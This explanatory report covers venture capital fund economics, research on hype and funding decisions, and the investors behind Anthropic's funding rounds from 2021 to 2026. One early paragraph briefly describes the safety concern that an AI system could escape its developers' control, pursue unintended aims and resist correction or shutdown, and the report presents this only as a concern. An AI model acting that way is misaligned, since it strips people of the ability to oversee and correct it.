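# Venture investors, AI safety concerns and hype

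## How venture capital works and what AI safety concerns ask of it

Venture capital is money that specialised firms invest in young private companies in return for part ownership. A venture firm raises a fund from outside investors, buys stakes in a few dozen companies at most, and tries to sell those stakes years later for much more than it paid. The business took its modern form in the United States after the Second World War and later financed semiconductors, biotechnology and the internet. Most of the money now goes to artificial intelligence. According to the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2026), the industry's US trade body, AI companies took 82.7 percent of the $515.8 billion of American venture investment in the first nine months of 2026.

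Some of the largest venture investments go to frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Leaders of several of these labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have warned that such models could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic is also a safety-focused company, meaning that it states that reducing this danger is a founding purpose, whether or not it succeeds. How investors respond to a warning from a company they may fund depends partly on whether they find it credible and partly on how venture funds make money.

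### A fund from start to finish

A venture fund is a partnership with a fixed life, usually ten years. Its outside investors, called limited partners, are mostly pension funds, university endowments, sovereign wealth funds and offices that manage rich families' money. They supply nearly all the capital and, according to the NVCA (2026) yearbook, have no role in day-to-day decisions. The venture firm picks the companies and puts in little of its own money. *Fund Economics Report 2025* (Shad and Dowd, 2025) used data from some 2,000 private funds and found that the managers' median stake in a venture fund was 1.7 percent.

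The limited partners promise a sum at the start, and the firm calls for it in instalments as it finds companies to back. *The Economics of Private Equity Funds* (Metrick and Yasuda, 2007) describes the usual timetable. The firm may invest in new companies only during the first five years, and it spends the remaining five putting more money into those companies and selling its stakes.

The firm earns an annual management fee, typically 2 percent of the money promised to the fund, and a share of the profits, typically 20 percent, called carried interest. Shad and Dowd found that both figures have held steady across recent funds. A $1 billion fund charging a 2 percent fee brings in $20 million a year regardless of how its investments perform. Metrick and Yasuda modelled 238 venture and buyout funds raised between 1992 and 2006 and estimated that about 60 percent of the managers' expected revenue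 did not depend on performance. A firm therefore has a reason to raise large funds as well as to choose good companies.

A venture firm also has to raise its next fund before the last one has paid out. Successful firms go back to their limited partners every three to five years, according to Metrick and Yasuda, but the companies that went public in 2025 did so a median of 7.85 years after their first venture financing. In the meantime, much of what a firm can show its limited partners is paper gains.

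Those gains come from funding rounds. A company raises a small seed round to build its first product, then Series A, B, C and later rounds as it grows. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) argues that the chances of success are low, extremely skewed and unknowable until somebody invests, which helps explain why investors prefer to pay in stages. Each round also sets a new price for the whole company. If a firm invests $10 million in a company that both sides value at $40 million beforehand, the post-money valuation (the value including the new money) is $50 million and the firm owns 20 percent.

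The headline post-money valuation usually reflects the highest price in a funding round, and some investors pay less, according to the second-quarter report that the trade body NVCA produces with the data firm PitchBook (PitchBook-NVCA, 2026). The amount raised can also include earlier commitments, which accounted for $15 billion of the $65 billion Anthropic raised in 2026 at a post-money valuation of $965 billion.

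Venture investors usually get preferred stock for their money. If the company is sold or liquidated, holders of this stock recover their investment before founders and employees receive anything. The stock also typically comes with a board seat and a veto over major decisions, such as new fundraising or an acquisition. Some safety-focused companies ask investors to accept weaker rights than these.

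The fund gets its cash at the exit, when another company buys the business or the business sells shares to the public. The NVCA yearbook counted 1,396 acquisitions and 49 public offerings of American venture-backed companies in 2025, and the disclosed value of each group was a little over $100 billion. Exits have remained scarce since then. Only 18 companies went public in the third quarter of 2026, and some funds designed to last ten years are now nearly twenty years old.

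Much of the money behind the frontier labs comes from corporations, hedge funds and sovereign wealth funds rather than venture funds. These investors took part in roughly 30 percent of American venture deals in 2025, but those deals accounted for 83 percent of the money invested. Their aims can differ from those of venture funds. A cloud computing company that buys into a lab may also gain a customer, since the lab then spends much of the money on the investor's computers. The NVCA yearbook cites industry estimates that such circular deals may account for up to 30 percent of the money invested in AI.

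### The power law

One or two investments usually produce most of what a venture fund earns, a pattern investors call the power law. The classic early example is the American Research and Development Corporation, which invested $70,000 in a computer maker, Digital Equipment Corporation, in 1957 and got back about $355 million over fourteen years.

Suppose a fund invests one unit of money in each of 20 companies, the number of investments that Metrick and Yasuda found the median venture fund planned to make. One company returns 60 times the amount invested, four return twice the amount, and 15 return nothing. The fund gets back 60 + 8 = 68 units on the 20 it put in, or 3.4 times its money. If the most successful company had also returned nothing, the fund would have got back 8 units, or 0.4 times its money.

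To see who bears the difference, suppose the limited partners promise $100 million. The firm takes $2 million a year in fees for ten years and invests the remaining $80 million in the 20 companies, at $4 million each.

| | Winner succeeds | Winner fails |
|---|---|---|
| Proceeds from the 20 companies | $272 million | $32 million |
| Limited partners receive | $237.6 million | $32 million |
| Firm's share of profits | $34.4 million | nothing |
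| Firm's fees | $20 million | $20 million |

(The table assumes that limited partners recover their full $100 million before the firm takes its 20 percent, and it ignores the firm's own small stake.)

A failed investment costs this fund at most $4 million. Passing on the winner costs it $240 million in proceeds, less whatever the same $4 million earns elsewhere. Getting its money back on all 15 failures would have gained the fund only $60 million. Missing a winner is therefore the more expensive mistake, and a venture investor can be wrong most of the time and still do well.

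Real portfolios broadly resemble this example, though the average one is less extreme. *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven't Changed Much* (Levine, 2019) reports a study by the venture firm Correlation Ventures of more than 21,000 financings between 2004 and 2013. Almost two-thirds lost money, and about 4 percent returned more than ten times the amount invested. *Performance Data and the 'Babe Ruth' Effect in Venture Capital* (Dixon, 2015) uses records from a limited partner that had invested in hundreds of funds since 1985. About 6 percent of the investments generated some 60 percent of the returns. The best funds lost money on their investments more often than the merely good ones, but their big winners returned almost 70 times cost on average, compared with about 20 times for the good funds. Dixon was writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm with an interest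 in presenting bold bets as wise ones, but the data came from outside the firm.

Venture funds usually aim to return at least three times the money invested after fees, or about 3.5 times before them. Levine (2020) argues in *VC Fund Returns Are More Skewed Than You Think* that this is hard to reach without either an investment that returns 50 times its cost or an improbable number that return 10 times theirs. Most funds fall short. In Carta's *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance*, the median fund that started in 2017 had a multiple of 1.89, counting unsold stakes at their estimated value, and a fund at the threshold of the top tenth had a multiple of 4.08.

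Scott Shane, a professor of entrepreneurship who also runs a small venture fund, thinks investors draw the wrong lesson from all this. In Enterprising Investor's *Three Levers That Drive VC Returns* (2026), he argues that investors can learn to avoid obvious failures and to pay less, but that there is little evidence anyone can get reliably better at spotting extreme winners. Whether avoiding failures helps more than finding winners depends on how skewed the portfolio is. In Shane's example of 100 investments, the best one returns 50 times its cost but supplies less than a quarter of the total proceeds, so turning a tenth of the failures into modest successes helps more than raising the odds of that top winner by a tenth. In the 20-company example above, one company supplies nearly nine-tenths of the proceeds, so raising the odds of the top winner helps more. Shane may well be right about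 skill, but an investor deciding whether to turn down a plausible winner could still forgo far more by wrongly saying no than they could lose by wrongly investing.

AI has made those costs very visible. In mid-2026, PitchBook-NVCA forecast that SpaceX's public offering and the ones Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing would together generate more value than all American venture-backed exits since 2000. It called them "the greatest example of the VC power law". Many venture investors and their limited partners hold no stake in any of the three companies.

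This reasoning has limits. An investor who buys at a valuation of $965 billion would need the company to be worth about $58 trillion to make 60 times the money. Late investors are aiming for a smaller multiple, so they have less room for error. PitchBook-NVCA also warns that even if AI delivers on its promise, returns will be concentrated in a few companies, and many investors who paid high prices for the others will lose money.

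### What the safety concerns are, and what they might cost

The safety concern here is that advanced AI could cause harm on a very large scale. People could misuse a capable model to build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Developers could also lose control of an AI system, so that it pursues aims they did not intend and they can no longer correct it or shut it down. Some researchers think that loss of control could end in human extinction. Others consider this far-fetched, or think it distracts from harms that AI already causes.

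Someone who takes AI safety concerns seriously might ask an investor to accept several choices by a lab. The lab might hold back a finished model for months of further testing while its rivals sell theirs and the fund's ten-year term runs down. It might spend computing power and researchers' time on safety work that won't bring in revenue soon. It might adopt unusual governance, such as a board that answers to a charity or a trust, which reduces the control that preferred stock normally gives investors. It might also want its investors to support regulation, or at least not lobby against it.

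None of these is certain to lower returns. Customers may pay more for a model they can rely on, and an accident could bring lawsuits or a ban. Still, the structure of a fund discourages caution. A fund can lose only the money it put into a company, however much harm the company does to other people, while the gain from being first could be large enough to make the whole fund a success. Limited partners can have more to lose. A pension fund invests across the entire economy and pays benefits for decades, so a disaster would hurt it far more than one failed investment would, but the venture firm chooses the companies.

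*Effective altruism* is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, and many early funders of AI safety work belong to it. *Accelerationism*, in the debate over AI, is the view that people should develop the technology as fast as possible. Many of its supporters call it effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a play on effective altruism. *Hype* means public expectations about a technology that run ahead of the evidence and affect where money and attention go. Researchers have tried to measure this effect. People on both sides of the debate accuse others of hype. Critics of the labs say that warnings of catastrophe are hype, because calling a product dangerous makes it sound powerful. But the optimists' revenue forecasts may be hype too, and the venture industry's own trade body, the NVCA, asks in its yearbook whether the capital going into AI reflects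 the technology's "actual trajectory or the aspirational one".

### Four questions that people run together

When an investor dismisses a safety warning, or buys shares in the company that issued it, observers tend to read a whole worldview into the act. At least four separate questions are involved:

- Does the investor believe that the risk is real?
- Does the investor expect the risk to affect returns?
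- Does the investor favour regulation?
- Does the investor trust the company that gives the warning?

An investor can combine these answers in almost any way. Someone who thinks extinction is a real possibility might still leave it out when comparing investments, because it would wipe out every portfolio alike. Another investor might find the idea absurd but expect warnings about it to affect returns by delaying releases, worrying customers or prompting new laws.

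People's views on regulation are also a poor guide to what they believe about AI's dangers. NVCA wants a single federal standard for AI in place of differing state laws, arguing that companies cannot build under incompatible rules. A person could hold that position while thinking the danger is grave, trivial or unknowable. Some people who fear AI oppose regulating it because they expect the rules to hold back careful developers and leave careless ones alone. A company might also welcome rules for selfish reasons. Whether or not its warnings were true, a lab could attempt regulatory capture, which means shaping the rules it is subject to in its own interest, for example by burdening smaller rivals.

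A critic who distrusts a company may likewise mean either that its leaders exaggerate the danger to attract money or favourable laws, or that they are sincere but mistaken. Evidence for one charge does little to support the other.

Buying shares in an AI company says little about whether an investor believes its safety warnings. If a stake might return 60 times its cost, it needs only about a one in sixty chance of doing so to break even before fees, so an early investor could think the warnings foolish, expect the company to fail and still sensibly buy. A decision not to invest is just as hard to interpret, since the price may have been too high or the investor may already have owned part of a competitor. Public statements are also hard to interpret, because an investor in a rival lab gains from calling the warnings a sales pitch, while an investor in the lab that issued them gains from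 calling them responsible. These interests are reasons to check both investors' claims against other evidence, but they do not show that either is wrong.

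## What research shows about hype and funding decisions

Hype is hard to measure because a promising technology and excitement about it usually appear together, so it is rarely clear which one investors are paying for. The clearest tests come from companies that changed their names but little else.

### A new name for the same business

During the internet boom, venture investment rose from $1.5 billion in 1994 to $90 billion in 2000, according to Tech Policy Press' *Expanding Hype Literacy to Protect Democracy*. Many companies added ".com" to their names in those years, including some that did little business online. Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied 95 listed companies that made the change in 1998 and 1999. Rau writes that over the ten days around the announcement, the companies' abnormal returns, meaning share gains beyond what the wider market would lead one to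 expect, added up to about 74 percent.

*A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001) also found that companies with hardly any internet business gained about as much as companies with a lot of it. That is hard to explain unless the name itself influenced investors. The companies chose whether and when to rename themselves, so this was not quite an experiment, and some may have been announcing real plans to move online. But the short window makes other causes unlikely, and a plan to move online seems a weak reason for a 74 percent gain.

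In *Changing Names with Style*, Cooper, Gulen and Rau (2005) studied mutual funds that changed their names to match a fashionable investment style. In the year after the change, these funds drew an average of 28 percent more new money than otherwise expected, but their performance did not improve. They attracted about as much money whether or not their holdings matched the new name.

People can buy a share or a mutual fund in a few minutes, but venture investors work more slowly. *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2016) reports that the average venture firm spends 118 hours investigating a company and calls ten references before investing. A name that impresses a day trader might not impress a venture investor after that much research, so the dot-com results may not apply to venture capital.

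### Europe's "AI startups"

The best-known evidence on AI labels comes from *The State of AI 2019* (2019), a report by the venture firm MMC Ventures. Researchers individually reviewed 2,830 supposed AI startups in 13 European countries and found evidence in 1,580 cases that AI mattered to what the company was offering. MMC called this approximately 60 percent, though it is nearer 56. Barclays (2019), the bank that worked with MMC on the report, reported the remainder, saying that 40 percent of "AI" companies showed little evidence of AI.

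HEC Paris, a business school, points out that many of the companies did not advertise themselves as AI businesses, so the label must have come from someone else. A company could also use some AI without it being important to the product. The figure therefore doesn't show that two in five founders were lying to their investors.

HEC Paris also reports that companies with the AI label can attract between 15 and 50 percent more funding than other technology firms. MMC's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label, although it is often read that way, because AI companies differ from other software companies in many other respects. AI companies may raise more because they need more. MMC mentions the longer wait for a first usable product, the high cost of specialists and the larger teams needed for complicated installations.

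MMC also thought that some of the premium came from too much money being available for the limited number of companies worth backing. Venture investment in early-stage AI companies had grown fifteen-fold worldwide in five years. MMC expected the premium to shrink as more AI companies appeared, and noted that the gap in the size of funding rounds was already narrowing.

To isolate the effect of the AI label, a researcher would have to compare the funding of the 1,250 companies without evidence of AI with that of similar software companies that nobody had called AI companies. Comparing AI companies with all other software companies shows that investors paid more for the AI companies, but not whether they were paying for the technology, the talent or the excitement.

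MMC had put half the money it invested in the previous two years into AI companies, but it warned other investors that AI valuations could be elevated. It advised them to consider whether they were willing to "overpay".

### What happens to startups from boom years

If hype leads investors to back worse companies, the companies they choose during booms should do worse. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, tested this on 12,285 American startups that first received venture funding between 1985 and 2004, and followed them through 2010. They measured how hot the market was by counting the other startups that got their first funding in the same quarter.

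| | First funded in a busy quarter | First funded in a quiet quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 32% | 18% |
| Went public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value on going public | $376 million | $200 million |
| Average money raised before going public | $51 million | $32 million |
| Average citations per patent, for companies that went public | 8.4 | 5.5 |

Startups funded in busy quarters failed more often, but the ones that went public were worth more and had produced more influential patents. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf adjusted for differences such as industry, location and the startup's age, and compared a quarter at the 75th percentile of activity with one at the 25th. Startups funded in the busier quarter had a 35 percent chance of failure, compared with 20 percent for the others, and those that went public were worth $54 million more.

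A higher failure rate therefore doesn't show that investors chose badly. By the raw averages in the table, 100 startups from busy quarters produced about $3.8 billion of value at their public offerings, compared with $2.6 billion for 100 startups from quiet ones, even though far more of the busy-quarter startups failed. This rough calculation leaves out acquisitions, the extra money that investors put in, and the level of share prices when each company went public. But it shows how a fund that depends on one or two big winners could do well in a boom even when many startups go bankrupt.

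The internet bubble accounts for some of the pattern. When Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf left out companies first funded from 1998 to 2000, the link between busy quarters and failure shrank by more than half but did not disappear. The link between busy quarters and higher values at the public offering barely changed.

This pattern has two obvious explanations. Booms might coincide with the arrival of risky new technologies that attract the money, or the money might change which companies investors are willing to back. To separate the two, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf needed a change in the supply of venture money that was unrelated to the quality of new ideas. They used investment in buyout funds, which buy established companies, largely with borrowed money. Pension funds and endowments often treat buyout and venture funds as a single category, so when they put more into one, they tend to put more into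 the other.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the money that buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier to predict how busy the venture market would be. They then looked only at the part of each boom that this prediction could explain. The pattern got stronger, which suggests that plentiful money does push investors towards riskier companies. The method assumes, though nobody can fully check this, that buyout fundraising doesn't forecast how risky new technologies will be two years later.

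The same investors changed their behaviour between quiet and busy times, so the results don't come only from newcomers who enter at the market's peak. But the companies that less experienced investors backed in busy quarters failed more often, without larger successes to make up for it. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf suspect that only experienced firms profit from unusual bets in a boom, although they lacked the data to calculate returns.

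Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf offer an explanation that doesn't assume investors are foolish. A startup needs several rounds of money, and even a good one will fail if no one funds the next round. In a companion paper on financing risk, they argue that this danger does most harm to the most innovative companies. Investors worry about it less when money is plentiful, and extremely new technologies may need a hot market to get through their early years. This research doesn't measure hype directly, because a count of funded startups doesn't show what the investors believed or whether they had good reason to.

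### What investors say about their own decisions

Gompers and colleagues surveyed almost 900 investors at 681 venture firms between November 2015 and March 2016. The sample leans towards successful investors. Of the people contacted, 37 percent of the graduates of one leading business school replied, compared with only 4 percent of those whose details came from a commercial database. Investors from 76 percent of the 50 most active firms took part.

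When asked what mattered most in choosing a company, 47 percent of venture capital firms named the management team and 37 percent named something about the business, such as its product or market. Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2020) describe the team as only "somewhat more important" in the published version of the study. Expectations can still have considerable influence, since investors judge a team partly by what they think it will build.

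Venture investors rely less on numbers than an outsider might expect. One firm in five did not forecast a company's cash flows before investing, and nearly one in three early-stage investors did not. Almost half said they often made decisions on gut feeling. They have sensible reasons, since a forecast for a company with no revenue is mostly guesswork, and respondents reported that fewer than 30 percent of their companies met their projections. Still, only one firm in ten analysed its own past decisions with data, so most had no systematic way to check whether their instincts were good.

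In the survey by Gompers and colleagues, about 91 percent of respondents thought that unicorns, private companies worth more than $1 billion, were overvalued. Those who had invested in one were just as likely to think so as those who hadn't, which the researchers take as a sign that respondents answered honestly. It also means that owning a stake in an expensive company is poor evidence that an investor thinks such companies are worth the price. The investor might consider their own company an exception, or might have bought the stake when it was cheap.

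Survey answers can show what investors consider a respectable reason for a decision, but that may not be the reason they acted on. People don't always know why they did something, and few investors would enjoy admitting that they copied a rival. The answers also predate the current AI boom.

### Imitation, missed winners and limited partners

Copying other investors can be reasonable. If a respected firm invests after studying a company for weeks, others can learn from its decision. Venture capital relies on such signals. Gompers and colleagues found that other investors had referred about 20 percent of a typical firm's deals, and that firms made 65 percent of their investments jointly with others. The usual reasons for investing jointly were limited capital, complementary expertise and a wish to share risk. Copying becomes a problem when investors rely on each other's judgement and none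 of them has studied the company, because their agreement may then be mistaken for several independent opinions.

Investors may also copy each other to protect their reputations. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein make this argument in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990). Suppose that outsiders can't directly see which managers are skilled, but know that skilled managers tend to notice the same things. They will then tend to put a manager's failure down to bad luck if everyone else failed too, and to a lack of skill if the manager acted alone. Following the crowd can therefore be safer for a manager, even when their own information points the other way.

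Fear of missing a winner works differently, because it would affect even an investor who didn't know what others were doing. It follows from the power law, which makes missing a winner far more expensive than backing a failure. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf give the example of Google. Sequoia Capital invested $12.5 million in the company in 1999, when Yahoo and AltaVista already dominated internet search, and its stake was worth $4 billion by 2005. David Cowan, a partner at the rival firm Bessemer, declined even to meet Google's founders, who were renting his friend's garage.

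Investors may draw too strong a lesson from stories like this, because they have less reason to remember the search engines they were right to ignore. Fear of missing a winner is a good reason to accept long odds at a low price, but not at any price. Competition makes overpaying more likely. Firms in the survey made 1.7 formal offers for every investment they completed, partly because founders had other offers to choose from. Yet only 43 percent said pressure from rival investors was an important influence on the valuations they offered, and 3 percent said it was the most important one.

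Limited partners also add pressure through the timing of their investments. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe pension funds and endowments as allocating money mainly on past results, so a venture firm may have the most to spend just after prices have risen. Companies in a fashionable field can also quickly give a firm the paper gains it needs to raise its next fund, since each new round tends to come at a higher price.

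It is less clear how much limited partners push firms to follow the crowd. Most investors told Gompers and colleagues that their limited partners cared more about a fund's absolute returns than about how the fund compared with others. If those investors are right, a firm that misses a fashionable company has less to fear from its limited partners than the herding theory suggests, as long as its returns are good.

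### Expectations that help to make themselves true

Sociologists of technology have argued since the 1990s that expectations about a technology help determine whether they come true. The Dutch researcher Harro van Lente described how a promise can turn into a requirement. If enough people accept a claim about what a technology will be able to do, companies and governments fund it, researchers move into the field, and those already there come under pressure to deliver what was promised.

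Moore's law is the standard example of a prediction that became a target. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and predicted that this would continue. He later changed the period to two years. Chip companies came to plan around the forecast because each assumed its competitors would keep up, and they spent billions of dollars trying to meet it.

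Mads Borup, Nik Brown and colleagues drew this work together in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006). They argue that expectations attract investment, give people roles and connect groups that otherwise have little contact, such as scientists and financiers. Strong early promises can help a new field get started, but if those promises go unmet, disappointment can drive money and people away from work that still has value.

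This could apply to a company that trains AI models. If investors expect it to succeed, it can afford more computing power and better researchers, which make success more likely. A lab with no product can raise money this way. But money helps only if the goal is achievable. The blood-testing company Theranos raised more than $700 million and hired hundreds of people, and its machine still could not do what the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, had promised.

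This makes hype harder to identify afterwards. Suppose investors backed a forecast despite having little evidence for it, and their money then made it come true. The forecast would be right, even though the evidence hadn't justified it when they invested. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf partly addressed this by adjusting for how much money each startup had raised before going public, and found that companies from busy quarters were still worth more. They could not adjust for everything else that high expectations bring, such as eager job applicants and customers.

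### Criti-hype and warnings that are correct

Both promoters and critics can spread high expectations. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, for criticism that depends on hype and adds to it. The critic accepts a company's claims about its product but presents the claimed benefit as a danger. If a firm boasts that its software can control what people buy, the critic warns that the software is controlling people, and neither has checked whether it works. One of Vinsel's examples was *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 documentary about social media companies' power over their users.

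Vinsel thinks this does harm in two ways. It gives companies free publicity, since a product said to threaten free will sounds powerful. It also uses up attention. The National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises Vinsel's later complaint, from 2024, that academics who condemn the harms of technology often study the newest fashionable inventions, which few people use yet, and neglect the technologies that are hurting people now.

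The idea soon reached the debate about AI and extinction. Vice's podcast episode with Vinsel, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, treated talk of AI ruining everyone as something people say "when they're selling something". This goes further than the original idea, because Vinsel was writing mainly about outside critics who repeat a company's claims, while the labs are accused of using warnings about their own products as marketing.

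Calling a warning criti-hype criticizes how someone arrived at it, but doesn't settle whether the warning is correct. If two people say that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and one has read the company's announcement while the other has tested the model with biologists, only the first is guilty of criti-hype. That person may still be right, and the way to find out is to look at the evidence about the model.

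A warning can also attract money to a dangerous technology and still be correct. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, telling President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. No one had yet produced a nuclear chain reaction. Szilard wanted funds for research on one, and an official committee soon approved $6,000. Six years after the letter, the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, though in 1939 a sceptic could have said that the physicists were exaggerating the importance of their field while asking for money.

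Some of the AI industry's harshest critics object to the word "hype" too. Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer, who link AI to job losses and far-right politics, disagree with critics who call it a bubble or a scam, or who call AI doomerism advertising. A technology can change people's lives even if it attracts absurd claims, and in *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us* they argue that such labels fall well short of explaining what is going on.

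### False claims and high prices in the AI boom

AI companies received more than four-fifths of American venture investment in the first nine months of 2026. This shows how concentrated the money is, but it is weaker evidence about how most investors think, because the share is measured in dollars and a few enormous rounds dominate the total. Anthropic's $65 billion round alone equals about an eighth of what all American startups raised in those months.

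Investors have so much money to put into AI companies that other companies can gain by resembling them, and American authorities have accused some of lying to do so. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. Saniger had raised more than $40 million, telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases automatically. According to the indictment, the app's automation rate was effectively zero, and contractors in the Philippines were entering the orders by hand.

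Investors in public companies have faced similar claims. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto Automation had misled the public about an AI system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had said the system removed the need for staff to take orders, but people had to step in for the vast majority of them.

Fraud differs from hype in that a fraudster knows a claim is false, while people who spread hype may believe it. Fraud cases show that professional investors can spend a lot of time examining a company and still fail to find out whether its central product exists. They are limited evidence that false claims cause people to invest, because American prosecutors must show that a false statement would have mattered to a reasonable investor, but not that anyone would have refused to invest without it. A handful of cases also can't show how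 common false claims are.

High prices are even harder to interpret. Suppose investors value a company with no product at $1 billion. They think it has a 3 percent chance of being worth $100 billion in ten years and will otherwise be worth nothing. The average outcome is $3 billion, three times what they paid, which is roughly what a venture fund hopes for. But the company has a 97 percent chance of failing, and if it does, the price will look ridiculous in hindsight. If the true chance of success was only 0.3 percent, the average outcome was $300 million and the investors paid more than three times that, but the most likely result is still failure.

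One company's price and fate are not enough to tell whether hype inflated its valuation. A critic would need to compare what investors expected with the evidence they had at the time, or follow a large group of similar companies until most have failed or paid out. It is too early to do the second for the companies at the centre of the current boom.

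## Anthropic's private funding, 2021 to 2026: who declined, who invested and why

Anthropic raised more than $110 billion in eight funding rounds between May 2021 and May 2026. Several investors have published their reasons for investing, and a few people have explained why they or others declined. These accounts are unusually good evidence of how investors see a safety-focused company, although much of this evidence dates from after Anthropic had succeeded and comes from people with a stake in the company.

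Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president. Dario Amodei had led OpenAI's work on GPT-3, a 2020 language model and forerunner of ChatGPT.

| Round | Date | Amount | Valuation | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | May 2021 | $124 million | not announced | Jaan Tallinn |
| Series B | 2022 | $580 million | $3.4 billion | Sam Bankman-Fried |
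| Series C | May 2023 | $450 million | over $4 billion | Spark Capital |
| Series D | December 2023 to April 2024 | $750 million sought | about $18 billion | Menlo Ventures |
| Series E | March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | Lightspeed Venture Partners |
| Series F | September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | ICONIQ |
| Series G | February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC and Coatue |
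| Series H | May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia |

Anthropic did not announce a valuation for its first three rounds. The Series B figure comes from Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024), and the Series C figure from a partner at Menlo.

Venture firms supplied only part of the money. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* reports that by July 2025 Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $3 billion, of the nearly $20 billion total. Hedge funds, mutual funds and sovereign wealth funds joined in later rounds. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding* reports that by May 2026 Anthropic's valuation had passed that of OpenAI, which had raised money at $852 billion two months earlier.

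### The first backers and FTX's stake

Anthropic (2021) named five investors in its first round, and none was a conventional venture firm. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led the round. The others were Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Tallinn and Moskovitz were already funding AI safety work. Anthropic said it expected to focus on research for the time being, so its backers could not count on early sales.

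Schmidt's reasons were more conventional. He told Big Technology that Anthropic had no revenue, market or product, so he had to judge the people, and that he thought it would be "a very interesting research lab". Amodei remembers telling potential investors that the company had the talent to build leading models at a tenth of the usual cost. An investor could accept that pitch without having an opinion on whether AI was dangerous.

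Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was a prominent effective altruist, led the second round. Anthropic also listed two of his senior colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, among the investors. FTX supplied $500 million of the round's $580 million, reportedly for 13.56 percent of the company. Amodei told Big Technology that Bankman-Fried seemed a good fit because he was optimistic about AI and interested in safety. But Amodei said there were enough red flags to keep him off the board and give him non-voting shares.

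FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The scandal hurt effective altruism's reputation, but Anthropic kept the money. The stake passed to the estate collecting assets for FTX's creditors, and by early 2024 new shares had diluted the stake to about 7.8 percent, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute.

The FTX estate sold its Anthropic shares in two stages. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* describes the first, in March 2024. The largest buyer, a company tied to the Abu Dhabi state investor Mubadala, paid nearly $500 million, and the trading firm Jane Street bought nearly $100 million worth. Patrick reports in *FTX sells remaining Anthropic shares for $452m* that the estate sold its remaining 15 million shares a few months later at $30 each.

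Together the sales brought in about $1.34 billion, 2.7 times what FTX had paid roughly two years earlier. That was close to the market value given in Blockworks' *FTX wants to unload $1.4B Anthropic stake*, which was based on the $18 billion Series D valuation. In June 2026 BeInCrypto's *SBF Sold Too Early* estimated that the shares would be worth more than $30 billion, at least 60 times their cost. The estimate is rough because it depends on how much later rounds would have diluted the stake.

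The FTX estate had to repay creditors, so its decision to sell doesn't show what anyone thought of Anthropic. The original purchase is easier to interpret because Bankman-Fried cared about AI safety and also expected AI to succeed, though it is hard to say how much each reason mattered. He was also investing money that, as it turned out, he had no right to risk.

### The story of the 21 refusals

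In April 2026, Anjney Midha told the podcast 20VC that he had introduced Anthropic's founders to 22 venture investors during its early fundraising and that 21 had said no. Most of them asked, "what's GPT-3?", according to *The Early Days of Anthropic*, Podcast Digest's summary of the interview. The founders had hoped for $500 million and cut their target to about $100 million. Andreessen Horowitz's *Anjney Midha*, a biography from his time as a partner there, lists Anthropic among the companies he backed with his own money.

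If Midha remembers this correctly, more of the refusals came from ignorance of the technology than from dislike of safety. An investor who had never heard of GPT-3 could not judge whether its successors could be dangerous, or whether worrying about them would make a company less profitable.

The story is partly supported by other evidence. Anthropic's announced round was close to the reduced target, and the list of investors included no conventional venture firms. But this doesn't confirm how many investors refused or why. Midha was describing conversations from about five years earlier, and the 21 investors remain anonymous, so nobody can ask for their side. The summary also credits Bankman-Fried and Amazon with helping to close the first round, although Bankman-Fried first invested in 2022 and Amazon in 2023. Several rounds have been conflated, either in Midha's account or in the summary.

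Midha also benefits from the story that almost everyone else missed the opportunity, because a reputation for good judgement helps an investor raise money. 20VC's *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026) calls him a founding investor, and his new company, AMP, took part in the Series G and Series H.

The size of the request alone could have put investors off. Menlo, an established firm, later found that it could invest at most $100 million in Anthropic from its $750 million main fund. A $500 million round would have needed five firms that size to each invest their maximum in a company with no product. Investors who asked "What's GPT-3?" may not have known what it was, but they might have refused even if they had.

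Tallinn remembers the period differently. He has written that Anthropic could have raised as much without him and Moskovitz, perhaps at a higher valuation, and that as he understands it, the founders did not want venture capital's pursuit of profit to play a big part in their early strategy. If so, the absence of venture firms was partly the founders' choice. Tallinn, too, has a stake in his account, because critics accuse him of helping to speed up a technology he fears, and the accusation is weaker if the money would have come from somewhere else. Both accounts may be partly true, since the founders could have sought a very large sum from venture firms, failed, and then preferred to raise a smaller one from sympathetic individuals.

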